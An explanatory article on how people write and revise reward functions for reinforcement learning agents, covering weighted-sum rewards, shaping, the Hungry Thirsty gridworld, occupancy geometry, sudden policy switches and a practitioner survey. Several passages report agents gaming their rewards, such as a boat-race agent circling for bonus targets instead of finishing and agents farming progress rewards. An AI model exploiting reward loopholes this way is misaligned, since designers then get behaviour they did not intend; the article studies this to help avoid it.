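# Human-in-the-loop reward specification in reinforcement learning

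## How a reward function is written and revised by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to maximize its total reward. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces those numbers, a task that Roy (2024) calls reward specification in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Roy remarks that many researchers never face this task because they work on benchmarks that come with a reward attached. Anyone who wants a robot or a car to do a new job has to specify the reward. Usually a person writes one by hand, trains an agent on it, looks at what the agent does, changes the numbers and trains again.

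### The basic terms

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. For a car, it might include the position, the speed and the surrounding traffic. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking. It leads to a new state, often with some randomness. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy.

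The reward function r gives the agent a number at each step. The return G of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, usually with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 90% of its value. At γ = 0.8 it counts for about 11%, so a long route to a distant reward may no longer be worthwhile. The discount factor is formally part of the problem definition, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that in practice people choose it to make learning work, much as they choose the learning rate.

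The agent maximises the return, not the reward at any single step. It will take a penalty now for more reward later, and a small reward available on every step may outweigh a large one available once. The return also differs from the task metric, the measure of success the designer cares about. The designer hopes that a policy with a high return will also do well on the task metric, but a high return does not guarantee this.

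### Rewards as weighted sums

Most hand-written rewards have the same form. The designer picks some measurable features of behaviour, φ₁ to φₙ, gives each one a weight, and adds up the products:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as the typical form in its field. An early example comes from *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write its reward out as

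r = 1·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Here Δ is the change since the last step, d is the distance covered towards the goal in metres, v is speed in km/h, c is collision damage, and s and o are the fractions of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. A car that covers one metre in a step while gaining 2 km/h receives a reward of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If half of the car also slides onto the sidewalk in that step, the reward falls by 2 × 0.5 = 1, to 0.1.

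The formula is short but hard to read correctly. A weight means nothing without its unit, since 1 per metre is the same as 1,000 per kilometre. The damage weight looks negligible, and it is if damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues report, because total damage then subtracts only as much reward as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever reward it would still have earned. The sidewalk term penalizes the change in overlap, so a car loses 2 when it mounts the sidewalk and regains 2 when it leaves. Without discounting, the time it spends there doesn't affect the total reward, which one sees only by adding up a whole drive.

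Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every return by ten but doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. Shi and Knox (2026) express this geometrically in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* by saying that only the direction of the weight vector matters. The designer is therefore setting exchange rates between outcomes. In the driving reward, for example, putting the whole car on the sidewalk cancels out two metres of progress.

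To choose the features, Shi and Knox suggest listing objectives and asking why each one matters until the answers stop changing. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be about time, which can be measured as trip duration in seconds. Passenger comfort is harder to measure, because someone must first decide what to use as a stand-in for it.

The features in a weighted sum can be as nonlinear as the designer likes. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, for example, penalises the square of the steering angle. But according to the driving survey, too many terms make tuning harder and send the agent conflicting signals. One set of weights must also serve every situation the agent will meet. In the lane-merging task of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the weights on six features, including distance to other vehicles, progress and control effort,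 must suit both empty and crowded roads.

If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, the return is a weighted sum of the feature totals over the run. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses this form, writing the reward for a trajectory ξ as w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) holds the features of the whole trajectory. How much a change in the weights changes the feature totals depends on the policy's occupancy, which is how often it visits each state.

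### Why designers do not simply reward success

The obvious reward is the task metric, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but agents often fail to learn from it because it is sparse. An untrained robot arm learning to press a button moves at random and almost never presses it, so nearly every attempt scores 0, even when the arm comes close. Designers therefore write a dense reward, which also gives credit for intermediate steps such as moving the hand closer to the button. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off in which rewards that are easy to learn from may be poorly aligned with the designer's intent, and well-aligned rewards may be too sparse to learn from.

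Adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster is called reward shaping. In its commonest form, according to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives R′ = R + F, where R is the original reward and F the extra one. One version is provably safe. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as follows. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), for instance its closeness to the goal, and for each move from s to s′ adds

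F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step towards the goal adds reward, and a step back takes it away. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the potentials at the start and the end, so the agent can't gain extra reward by taking a different route between them, and the best policy stays the same.

Shaping by intuition carries no such guarantee. If the designer rewards progress but forgets to penalize going backwards, the agent can drive in circles, collecting the progress reward on each lap and never arriving. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi mention an agent in a boat race for which the highest-reward policy was to keep hitting bonus targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. These failures are easy to spot. Knox and colleagues worry more about less obvious ones, where shaping speeds up learning but also lowers the best performance the agent can reach, so the designer sees only the improvement.

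### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Much of the research on how people set rewards uses a small test problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) and Booth and colleagues later modified. In the modified version, an agent acts for 200 steps on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random for each new agent, and walls block some moves. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that is not thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry ("fed").

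A reward function for this task is four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

| Condition of the agent | Symbol | Task metric | Best reward in the 2009 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | b | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | c | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | d | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward is again linear, with four features, exactly one of which equals 1 at any step. The sparse reward has weights [0, 0, 1, 1]. The reward functions in these experiments cannot refer to the agent's location, so the designer cannot reward the agent for approaching the food. The only hint the designer can give is to reward the agent differently when it is thirsty than when it is not.

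That hint can matter a great deal. Singh and colleagues used a continuing version of the task, in which the agent had one lifetime of 75,000 steps on the 6 × 6 grid, and searched exhaustively through 3,240 reward functions. The plain reward for being fed did very poorly. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it was not. The gain was largest when that difference was 0.04, as it is in the table. Only a narrow range of penalties for thirst helped. If the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent kept its thirst down and ate little.

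In Booth and colleagues' shorter version, learning algorithms can often learn from the sparse reward, though many learn faster from a shaped one. The difficulty varies with the layout. On the 4 × 4 grid, food and water are between three and nine steps apart. An agent that has just drunk has about a 73% chance of still not being thirsty after three steps, and about a 39% chance after nine. On the larger grid, the longest trip is 16 steps, and the chance falls to about 19%.

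### One turn of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks the process into four steps: propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour and revise the reward. Researchers sometimes call this process "graduate student descent", and Knox and colleagues call it trial-and-error reward design.

Suppose a designer reasons that thirst stops the agent from eating, so not being thirsty should earn the highest reward, and proposes [−1, 1, 1, 1]. The designer then picks a learner (a learning algorithm and settings such as the learning rate and discount factor) and starts training. Even in this toy world, Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes to train each agent that used a neural network.

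The agent learns to walk to the water and stay there, drinking. This is the right behavior under the reward function, because being fed earns no more reward than being hungry but not thirsty, and the trip to the food risks a reward of −1. For this reason, Booth and colleagues excluded every reward function with b at least as large as both c and d before running their simulations. The designer sees the agent at the water, works out why it stays there, lowers b to, say, −0.5, and trains the agent again.

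Bad behaviour is often hard to diagnose, because the reward may be wrong or the agent may not yet have learned to collect it. Knox and colleagues distinguish the two cases by comparing the return of the bad run with that of an imagined, similar run without the bad behaviour. If the bad run has the higher return, the reward has a loophole. If the good run does, the problem is more likely in the learner, and longer training or other settings may help more than changing the reward. Without such a check, a designer may change a reward that was already correct.

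### What the designer can look at

The designer can watch the agent, either in a recording of the finished policy or live during training. Watching is a good way to spot odd behaviour that nobody thought to measure. But a recording shows only a handful of runs, and some quantities, such as force, are not visible on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

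Learning curves show how the task metric and the return change over training time. A rising task metric means the agent is getting better at the job, but the return can rise just because the agent is collecting more of the current reward. In the example above, the return climbs and levels off as it would in a successful run, while the count of fed steps stays near zero. That gap is the clearest sign of a bad reward, and a designer who plots only the return will miss it. Returns also can't be compared between versions of a reward, because each revision changes the scale.

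Per-feature totals break the return into its parts and show which term supplies most of the agent's reward, which a single curve of the total return can't show. Automated systems now use them heavily. In one run of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, the model produced eight rewards for a button-pressing robot, and the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Before revising the best reward, the model received a record of how its separate terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The more recent *ROOT* (2026) records the same kind of curves and also renders the trained policy from several camera angles.

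A visitation heatmap is a picture of the environment shaded by how often the agent is in each place. Booth and colleagues gave their participants a notebook that drew one in red during training, with darker cells for more visits, beside live curves of the task metric and the undiscounted return. Participants could also replay a trained agent for one episode and look up the settings of earlier attempts. A heatmap covers far more behaviour than a video does, and a dark patch at the water is hard to overlook. However, it doesn't show the order of events. An agent that shuttles between food and water could produce much the same heatmap as one that spends the first half of its life at the water and the second half at the food.

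### Live feedback, automation and preferences

"Human in the loop" also describes systems in which a person watches the agent learn and gives praise or punishment as it goes. Abel and colleagues note that a hand-coded reward exists before learning starts and must give a sensible number for any state the agent might reach, whereas in a system such as TAMER the person sees a state and an action and returns a number on the spot. Live feedback spares the person from foreseeing everything, but Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that it always comes late and may refer to one action or to a whole stretch of behaviour. Someone who sets reward weights judges the agent's behaviour after training, rather than particular actions during it, and that judgement affects the agent only through changes to the weights.

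The two main alternatives to setting those numbers by hand are automated reward design and preference-based reward learning. In automated reward design, a program, now usually a language model, writes candidate reward functions, trains an agent on each and revises them from the results, with little human involvement. In preference-based reward learning, a person chooses the better of two examples of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to these choices. With a linear reward, each choice rules out the weights that would give the rejected example a higher reward.

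## What changing a weight does to behaviour, in theory

Suppose that training always produces a policy with the highest possible expected return. Real learners fall short of this, but the assumption separates the effect of the weights from that of the learning algorithm. It also explains why a designer can change a weight a great deal without affecting the agent's behaviour, then change it drastically with one more small adjustment.

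### Return as a sum over visits

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. It adds up, over all time steps, the reward the agent can expect at each one:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

The reward for taking action a in state s is the same number whenever it happens. So one can first collect all the visits to each state-action pair and multiply by the reward afterwards. The collected visits are the occupancy:

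d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) r(s, a)

(This d has no connection with the fourth number of the Hungry Thirsty reward.) If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ, the weights come out of the sum as well:

J(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The list μ(π) holds the expected total of each feature over a run. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights.

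In Hungry Thirsty, without discounting, μ is four counts that add up to 200 steps. Take an agent that spends 60 steps hungry and thirsty, 60 hungry but not thirsty, 20 fed and thirsty, and 60 fed and not thirsty. Under the reward [−1, −0.5, 1, 1], its return is −60 − 30 + 20 + 60 = −10. If the designer lowers the second weight by 0.1, the return of this policy falls by 6, because 60 steps are in that condition. The return of a policy with 150 steps there falls by 15. Changing a weight therefore changes every policy's return in proportion to its total for that feature, and the agent's behaviour changes only if a different policy then has the highest return.

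### What a heatmap shows and hides

A visitation heatmap shows all or part of a policy's occupancy, d(s, a). A complete heatmap would have one cell for every state-action pair, with each visit discounted. Since the return depends on the policy only through d(s, a), a designer could use this map to calculate that policy's return under any weights, without further training. Real heatmaps leave out some of this information, and some omissions matter more than others.

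The order of events is the most obvious thing that occupancy leaves out and, for this purpose, the most harmless. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe occupancy as what remains after "marginalizing out" the time variable. Two runs with the same visits in a different order have the same undiscounted return under every reward function of this kind, so leaving out the order loses nothing that the reward could have used. If the designer cares about order (for example, a kitchen robot should wash a pan before cooking in it), a reward on the plain states can't express that preference either. The state first needs an extra variable that records whether the pan has been washed.

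Discounting causes a subtler mismatch. A heatmap normally counts every visit equally, but at γ = 0.8 a visit at step 20 has about 1% of the weight of a visit at the start. A dark patch that the agent reached late may have contributed almost nothing to the return it was maximising.

Most heatmaps also leave out the actions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the full occupancy over states and actions determines the policy in every state the agent visits. The probability of an action is its share of the visits to that state. A map of states alone isn't enough to recover the policy, because an agent that drinks at the water shades the same cell as one that keeps walking into the wall beside it.

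The map's worst omission is any state variable other than location. A Hungry Thirsty state consists of a grid cell and whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A map of grid cells, such as the one Booth and colleagues gave their participants, adds together the steps an agent spends in each cell under all four combinations of hunger and thirst. But the reward depends only on hunger and thirst, which the map doesn't show. Suppose two agents each spend 50 steps at the food. The first eats throughout. The second arrives thirsty, so its attempts to eat all fail and it stays hungry. The patches on the map look identical, yet under [−1, −0.5, 1, 1] those steps earn the first agent 50 and the second −50.

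The map is of some use here. An agent can eat only at the food, so a pale food cell proves that it ate little, but a dark one doesn't show how much it ate. Four running totals beside the map, one for each condition, would supply the missing information, because those totals are μ.

### Why small changes can cause jumps

A deterministic policy picks one action in each state. The 16 cells of the 4 × 4 grid and the four combinations of hunger and thirst make 64 states. With six actions, that allows 6⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or roughly 10⁵⁰. This number is finite, and at least one of these policies is always optimal.

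Each of these policies has its own fixed list of feature totals. Policy A beats policy B when

w·(μ(A) − μ(B)) > 0

The weights that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat border through the origin of weight space. Policy A is best where the condition holds against every rival, so the weights that make it best form a cone with flat sides. However much the designer changes the weights within this cone, the best policy stays the same. On a border, two policies tie, and crossing it makes the other policy best.

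Karwowski and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of occupancies. The occupancies that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The return is a linear function on this solid, so finding the best policy is a linear program, and at least one corner is always optimal. As the reward function changes direction, the best policy stays at one corner for a while and then "snaps" to another.

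If the designer raises a single weight and leaves the rest alone, the best policy's total for that feature never falls. Let μ be the feature totals of the best policy under the old weights w, and μ′ those of the best policy under the new weights w′. Each policy is best under its own weights, so w·μ ≥ w·μ′ and w′·μ′ ≥ w′·μ. Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)·(μ′ − μ) ≥ 0, and since only one weight has gone up, its feature total can't have gone down. By the same argument, penalising collisions more will not produce more collisions, at least in a perfectly trained agent. The rule doesn't determine how far the total moves or what happens to the other features, and the task metric may depend on those.

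### A worked case at the water

The following sums are an illustration, a simplified version of Hungry Thirsty and not the result of an experiment. Let the reward be [−1, b, 1, 1] and compare two policies. Under the first, the agent stays at the water and earns b per step, since it is hungry but not thirsty. Under the second, it makes round trips. It walks D steps to the food at b per step, eats for ten steps at +1, becomes thirsty, and walks D steps back at −1. (Ten steps is the average wait for thirst when the chance is 10% per step.) One trip takes 10 + 2D steps, so the totals to compare are

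staying: b(10 + 2D)

round trip: 10 + bD − D

Staying is better when b > (10 − D)/(10 + D). This threshold is 1/3 when the food is five steps away and 1/19, or about 0.05, when it is nine steps away.

| Distance to food | Staying, b = 0.3 | Round trip, b = 0.3 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 6.0 | 6.5 | Round trip |
| 9 steps | 8.4 | 3.7 | Stay at the water |

The same reward function is therefore valid in one layout and invalid in the other. A designer who tests b = 0.3 only with the food nearby sees the agent eat half the time and has no reason to suspect a problem in the other layout.

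Behaviour near the border is just as awkward, because a small change in b can switch the best policy. In the five-step layout, an agent with b = 0.33 makes ten trips in 200 steps, eats on 100 of those steps and has a return of 66.5. With b = 0.34, the best policy never eats, and the return is 68. The change of 0.01 reduces the task metric to zero while the return rises slightly. Raising b from 0 to 0.33 doesn't change which of these two policies is better.

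The sums leave out thirst that begins on the way to the food or at the water, so the real borders lie somewhere else, but the failure does occur. Booth and colleagues found that the reward one expert submitted in their study, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but invalid when they were in opposite ones, where the best policy is to stay hungry and not thirsty. In the simplified version, the two policies nearly tie under this reward at nine steps (14.05 for the trip, 14 for staying), but at 16 steps, the longest distance on the larger grid, staying earns 21 and the trip 17.2.

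Discounting also moves the borders, because it changes the occupancies. For an agent that starts at the water with the food five steps away, the border rises from 0.33 without discounting to about 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.85 at γ = 0.8. A short-sighted agent is more willing to make the trip because the penalty for the thirsty walk home comes last, so discounting shrinks it the most.

### How bad the jumps are

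*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a general account of these jumps, applied mainly to language models. It starts from the fact that optimal values change continuously with the reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. If no entry of the reward function changes by more than ε, no value of Q* changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that bound is 100ε.

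The policy can jump at the next step, when the agent picks the action with the highest value. If there are finitely many actions and each state has a single best one, a small enough change in the reward leaves the policy unchanged. Xu proves that where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change can switch the choice. The proof raises the value of one tied action by ε and derives the reward function that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Randomising evenly among m tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because breaking the tie moves (m − 1)/m of the probability in that state, which is at least half.

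The smoothness result also implies that if the best action in a state beats the runner-up by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), it stays the best after any change of size ε. The guarantee is weak, since at γ = 0.99 a change of 0.01 requires a margin of 2, but it shows that behaviour is most likely to change in states where the agent was nearly indifferent between actions.

A switch in the best action in one state need not change the whole run much. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) studies problems in which the best policy divides the states into a few simple regions with one best action in each. In inventory control, a standard example, the best policy is to reorder when the stock falls below some level. A slightly different weight may shift that level by a unit or two, with little effect on behaviour. The Hungry Thirsty jump is so large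 because the tie occurs at the water, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on whether it leaves.

Many learning algorithms also make the switch more gradual by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) with a strength α. The best policy then spreads its probability over the actions, giving more to those of higher value. Xu proves that this policy varies continuously with the reward. A reward change of size ε moves at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 500ε, so a change of 0.001 could still move half the probability. A larger α makes the response smoother, but the agent then more often takes actions it has learned are worse.

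Xu also reports an experiment in which two versions of a large image-and-text model were trained on the same data with three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. The only difference was a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet the two versions scored very differently on safety and values benchmarks. This fits the theory but doesn't test it very well. Xu doesn't say how large the modification was and compares only one trained model with another, while acknowledging elsewhere that noise in training makes results vary from run to run.

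The same mechanism can be useful. Xu discusses a language model trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. Among equally correct answers, even this tiny weight gives the highest reward to the one whose reasoning is closest to the requested length, and the model learned to control its length. A small weight therefore suits a secondary preference that is meant to act only as a tie-breaker.

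### Training towards slightly wrong weights

In practice the agent approaches the best policy gradually, rather than jumping straight to it as assumed so far. Its behaviour may improve and then deteriorate during training even though the reward has not changed. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with the polytope. Early in training, the occupancy moves through the interior in the direction of the training reward. If that direction is within 90 degrees of the reward the designer wants, the true return rises. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true return.

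To find out how often optimising a training reward first raises and then lowers the true return, researchers generated small environments (gridworlds, cliffs, trees and random environments) and pairs of random reward functions. One of each pair served as the true reward, and blends of the two served as training rewards. They then solved for less and less random policies. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and this was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small. Because the rewards were random, the figure is not an estimate of how often human designers will run into the problem. But the result does mean that improvement over the first half of training is weak evidence that the weights are right.

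A designer who can put an upper limit on the angle can use Karwowski and colleagues' method to calculate when to stop training so that no decline occurs. The method prevented every decline in their experiments, but it stopped training early enough to lose 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies, but it may still affect learning. With an entropy bonus of fixed strength, making the reward ten times as large has the same effect as making the bonus one tenth as strong, so the policy becomes less random.

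Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank if all runs have the same length. In Hungry Thirsty, adding 1 to all four weights adds 200 to the undiscounted return of every policy. Since multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking either, the four weights have only two degrees of freedom that affect it. If the agent can end the run, however, a positive constant gives it a reason to keep going, and a negative one gives it a reason to finish quickly, even by crashing.

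Potential-based shaping, with its bonus F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′, is the most useful member of this family. Over T steps, only the potentials at the start and the end survive:

Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless run with γ < 1 and bounded Φ, the first term on the right goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Booth and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that shaping can leave the optimal policy unchanged in this way.

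When a run ends after 200 steps at γ = 0.99, the leftover term is still 13% of the final state's potential Φ, enough to give the agent an incentive to finish in a particular place. Setting Φ to zero at the end of the run removes this incentive.

Rewarding the agent on every step that it is not thirsty can keep it at the water for ever, as in the worked case. Suppose instead that Φ is 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. The agent then gains a reward when it quenches its thirst and loses it when thirst returns. Staying at the water and drinking earns nothing further (at γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.01 per step). Both rewards encourage drinking, but only the second leaves the best policy unchanged. The four-number reward in the experiments can't express this second reward, which depends on the change from one state to the next.

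For rewards attached to states and actions, potential-based changes are the only ones that shift every policy's return equally. A general reward function has one entry for each of the |S| × |A| state-action pairs, but Karwowski and colleagues prove that the achievable occupancies vary in only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The missing |S| dimensions correspond to the values of Φ, one for each state.

### Trade-offs that no weights select

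Some behaviour is out of reach however the designer sets the weights. Suppose a delivery robot serves two streets, with one feature for the number of parcels delivered in each. It has three possible policies, with feature totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third delivers fewer parcels overall because crossing between the streets takes time. The designer wants both streets to get their parcels, so the third policy looks best.

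If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, the balanced policy will never be selected. It earns 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the two extreme policies earns 10 times the larger weight, which is at least 5(w₁ + w₂). The balanced policy can win if both weights are negative and their ratio is between 2/3 and 3/2, because it delivers the fewest parcels. A designer who keeps w₁ at 1 and raises w₂ from 0.9 to 1.1 will see the robot abandon one street for the other, and may spend days looking for a balanced setting between the two. If the balanced policy had achieved (6, 6), any positive weights with a ratio between 2/3 and 3/2 would have selected it, including equal weights.

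*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a well-established limitation of weighted sums that they reach only the parts of the trade-off curve that bulge outwards. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same limitation in experiments on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure whose trade-off curve bends inwards. In this test problem, a submarine can fetch a small treasure quickly or a larger one slowly. An agent with a weighted-sum reward and 11 settings of the weights missed solutions in the hollow parts of the curve. An algorithm that stores a set of trade-offs, rather than reducing them to one number, missed only one solution.

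Another option is to combine the features differently. The Tchebycheff method sets a target for each feature and minimises the worst shortfall. With a target of (10, 10), the worst shortfall is 10 for each extreme policy and 6 for the balanced policy, so the method chooses the balanced one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends this method because it can reach every trade-off worth having, whereas weighted sums with deterministic policies can't. In the Deep-Sea Treasure experiment, it found several more solutions than the weighted sum but not all of them, so a learner can still miss trade-offs that are reachable in theory.

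If the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide which street to serve, its expected totals are (5, 5), better on both counts than the balanced policy's (4, 4). A single policy that randomises its actions can have the same expected totals, because any average of achievable occupancies is also achievable. Once randomising is allowed, the balanced policy no longer looks like a good compromise that the weights unfairly exclude.

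The mixture helps less than it seems to. At equal weights it earns 10, the same as either extreme, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to choose it, and the slightest imbalance in the weights makes one extreme strictly better. The mixture also achieves (5, 5) only on average, since the coin toss leaves one street with nothing on any given day. If the designer needs parcels delivered to both streets every day, (4, 4) may still be the right choice.

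A constraint can select the mixture even though weights can't. For example, the designer can ask for as many parcels as possible, subject to an average of at least five in each street. Milosevic and Scherf note that maximising a reward under linear limits on occupancy is still a linear program.

### Expectations as limits on occupancy

Such limits may also better describe what designers have in mind. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, assume that a person first expects certain behaviour and then writes a reward that they believe will produce it. An expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often the agent should be in those states. "Never enter this room" means an occupancy of 0, and "reach the goal" means an occupancy above 0. A designer could check both on a sufficiently detailed heatmap.

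The person works out the reward from their own understanding of the environment, which may be wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward human-sufficient if, under that understanding, every policy the person thinks the agent might choose meets all of the person's expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real environment fails to meet any one of those expectations.

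Their central example has two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state, and the person has them the wrong way round. No reward both looks right to the person and makes the agent press the correct switch, so there may be no single "true" reward to recover. This counts against methods such as inverse reward design, which tre
s the written reward as evidence about an intended one. The person's expectation that the agent should end up in the safe state applies both to the environment as the person imagines it and to the real one.

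Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that a full list of a person's expectations can be much longer than a reward function, and that people asked for one leave out whatever they believe to be impossible, such as a robot jumping onto the table. Their algorithm therefore works backwards from the written reward to the person's expectations. It handles only two kinds of expectation, states to avoid and states to visit, and it needs the person's picture of the environment as an input.

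1. In the person's picture, find every state that no best policy visits. These are the candidates for states to avoid.
2. Find every state that all the best policies visit. These are the candidates for states to visit.
3. In the real environment, look for a policy that avoids all of the first and visits all of the second, with a penalty for each failure.
4. If some failure is unavoidable, ask the person about the states involved ("do I need to avoid this?"), update the lists and try again.

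Each search is a linear program over occupancies. The first maximises visits to the state in question while keeping the return optimal. If the maximum is zero, no optimal policy visits that state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld in which the person's picture differed from reality, for example because the person didn't know about a movable walkway. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design that gives a high reward to all the candidates for visiting and a negative one to all the candidates for avoiding. These are the averages for the largest grid of each kind:

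| Environment | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the simplified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 cells. An older query method failed to solve any of the problems within 30 minutes. The new algorithm is proven never to return a policy that breaks an expectation, but the proof depends on assumptions that the experiments didn't test. A program answered the questions from the correct list, so the answers included no misunderstandings or changes of mind. The comparison with inverse reward design is also loose, because it uses a simplified version that leaves out the inference central to the original.

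The most doubtful assumption is that people reason correctly from their own picture of the world. Suppose the expert whose reward kept the agent at the water knew the rules and the layout perfectly but misjudged how the rewards would add up. The algorithm would find that no best policy visits the food and would list the food as a place to avoid. Staying at the water would satisfy everything on both lists, so the algorithm would return that policy without asking the expert any questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan's main algorithm protects designers from mistaken beliefs about the world, but not from misjudging what their reward implies. They also describe an extension for people who plan imperfectly.

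## Surveys and audits of how practitioners set rewards

The theory so far assumes a designer who changes weights, trains an agent and looks at the result. There is little direct evidence on how many people work this way or what they look at. Roy calls reward design a manual process of trial and error and supports this with three citations. One is to a paper that includes a survey of 24 people, and another is to an audit of 19 papers on driving. Those two works share three authors.

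### A survey of 24 practitioners

For the survey, Booth and colleagues invited practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities, offering a raffle for a $15 gift card. Participants had to have designed a reward function in the past year, and most questions were about their latest one. Of the 24 who finished, half had been working on a robotics task and a third on a gridworld.

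Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error to refine the reward, and two had not. On the other questions they could choose several answers:

| Question | Answer | Respondents (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| How did you write the first version? | Intuition about how the agent would learn | 15 |
| | Someone else's reward function | 15 |
| | Knowledge of how the agent should behave | 13 |
| | A performance objective for the task | 10 |
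| | Demonstrations | 6 |
| How did you judge each version? | Watching the agent after training | 18 |
| | Plotting a performance metric | 15 |
| | Watching the agent during training | 12 |
| | Plotting the return | 6 |
| | Scoring example trajectories | 2 |
| What did you do about poor behaviour? | Changed the reward to get past a plateau | 13 |
| | Changed the learner to get past a plateau | 11 |
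| | Changed the reward to close a loophole | 7 |
| | Saw no poor behaviour | 4 |

Watching the finished agent was the most common check. Nine people didn't plot a performance metric. Nobody mentioned visitation heatmaps. The questionnaire didn't list them, but it had a space for other methods, which everyone left empty.

The number of people who closed a loophole, seven, is a poor guide to how common loopholes are, because it leaves out any that respondents didn't notice, didn't understand or didn't fix. The answers about plateaus are also ambiguous. At least four people must have changed both the reward and the learner, since only 20 saw any poor behaviour, and someone who changes both can't easily tell which change helped. A reward revised to help a struggling learner may also suit few others, a possibility that Booth and colleagues later tested in simulations.

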